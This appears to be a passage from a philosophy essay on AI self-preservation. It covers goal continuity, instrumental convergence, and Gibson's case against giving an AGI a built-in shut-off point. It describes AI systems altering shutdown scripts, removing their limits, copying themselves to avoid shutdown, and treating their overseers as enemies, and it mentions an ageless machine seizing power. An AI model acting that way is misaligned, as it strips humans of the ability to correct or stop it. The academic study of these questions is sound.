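Bostrom says that continuity of goals might be a key part of survival for software agents, and suggests that it matters more than keeping the same body. Software can move to other machines and make exact copies of itself, so an agent needn't care much about any particular computer. It has more reason to care whether something with its goals will still be around to pursue them. This works well for a system that wants a cure for malaria, because a successor that wants the same cure will do just as well. It is less helpful to an agent whose only goal is to survive. If surviving means keeping the same goal, that agent has to preserve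 the goal of preserving that goal, which is circular and doesn't specify what to preserve.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Gallow finds that it would be biased towards protecting them, even when we draw its desires at random. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. Suppose a robot devoted to coffee can press a button that will make it devoted to tea. Once it has pressed the button, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. The obvious reply is that the robot still wanted coffee when it chose to press the button, and pressing it was a bad way to get coffee.

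Marshall's comparison raises a different difficulty. A rabbit running from a fox and an AI system changing a shutdown script both seem to be keeping themselves going, but the rabbit does this even when nothing is chasing it. It breathes, digests, keeps warm, fights infections and repairs its tissues. The lining of its gut absorbs food, which the rabbit uses to rebuild that lining every few days. The rabbit is alive only while this making and repairing continues.

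A language model's weights don't wear out with use, and the model doesn't make them out of anything it takes in. People supply the electricity and replace the broken machines. If staying alive means what it does for a rabbit, these systems don't stay alive, and Rand's and Ho's arguments about living things don't apply to them. Getting past the shutdown script would therefore be much less like escaping from a fox than it looks. A future system that ran its own power station and made its own chips would be more like the rabbit. The difference doesn't rule out an AI system wanting to exist, because an agent can want something to continue even if that thing isn't alive, as people do with a language or a family firm.

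### Whether to make an artificial person mortal

Suppose engineers have established that a system wants to go on existing for its own sake. Frankfurt's view suggests that this desire could be a starting point for its reasons, as the love of living is for people. Moen and Raz would first ask whether the system feels anything, and whether anything could be good or bad for it. If neither is true, switching it off does it no harm, even if it objects.

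In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) considers a machine that should want to continue existing. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a mind comparable to a person's and the same moral importance. It wouldn't age, because engineers could replace its hardware as it wore out. Gibson asks whether they should also build in a shut-off point that it couldn't avoid, so that it would die eventually even if nothing went wrong. People would have a duty to supply it with power and repairs for as long as it lived, so a mortal AGI might be easier to live with.

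His main objection is that the shut-off point would deprive someone of life they could have had. He compares this to altering an embryo so that the child will live for forty years instead of eighty, but thinks the shut-off point is worse, because the child would eventually have died of ageing and the AGI would not. This slightly exaggerates the difference, since an ageless AGI could still die in an accident. If its yearly risk of death were 1%, it could expect to live for about a hundred years. A shut-off point at forty years would reduce this to about 33, a very large but finite loss.

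Gibson also assumes that the AGI with the shut-off point would be the same individual as the one without it. If adding the shut-off point produced a different individual, that individual couldn't complain that it might have lived longer, because the longer life would have belonged to someone else.

One reason for making the AGI mortal is to spare it the troubles that Elina had in Čapek's play. Gibson doubts that it would need sparing. Nobody would have to design it to put things off or get bored. Its excellent memory might be a disadvantage, because it couldn't enjoy old pleasures as if they were new, but it might be able to delete some memories, at some risk of damaging itself. If it did come to hate its life, it could end its life or ask someone to help. That option seems a much better protection against misery than a date of death chosen by its makers, provided they actually let it choose.

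Making some AGIs mortal and others ageless would raise fairness problems. A company might sell the mortal ones for less, and Gibson thinks it is plainly wrong to let buyers' budgets decide how long such beings live. If all AGIs were ageless, their population could keep growing and need ever more electricity, silicon and cobalt. Long human lives raise the same worry, but in the case of AGIs, companies could stop making new ones.

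The strongest reason for a shut-off point is that people have often had to wait for a tyrant to die, and an ageless machine that seized power might never do so. Gibson accepts that this makes mortality the prudent choice, but concludes that it isn't enough to justify the harm. He also admits that the AGI might remove the limit or copy itself before it was shut off.

How likely an AGI would be to try to avoid being shut off at forty depends on what it wanted. If its ultimate goal was its own existence, it would have strong reason to spend those years looking for a way to avoid the shut-off, and to treat the people who imposed it as enemies. An AGI that wanted above all to see malaria cured might accept being shut off and leave good notes for its successor. Designers who could choose an AGI's goals might therefore get more safety from that choice than from the shut-off. They might even make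 an AGI that didn't mind dying at forty. Gibson's objection would still apply, because the AGI would lose the same number of years. On Williams's view, it might have had no reason to want those years if all it cared about was a project it could finish before then.
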